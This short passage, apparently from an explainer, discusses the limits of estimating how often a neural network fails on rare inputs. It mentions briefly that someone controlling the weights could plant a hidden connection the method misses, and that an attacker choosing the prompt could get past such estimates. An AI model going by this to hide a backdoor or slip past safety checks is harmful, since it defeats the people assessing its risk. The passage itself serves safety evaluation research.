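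An estimate can be too low without any warning. The network may contain a connection that the method missed, and someone who controls the weights could plant one. Like a statistical certificate, the estimate describes random inputs, so it offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the prompt. Wu and Hilton could check their results because their model was small enough to run four billion times. For a large model and a much rarer failure, checking the estimate would take more runs than anyone could carry out.
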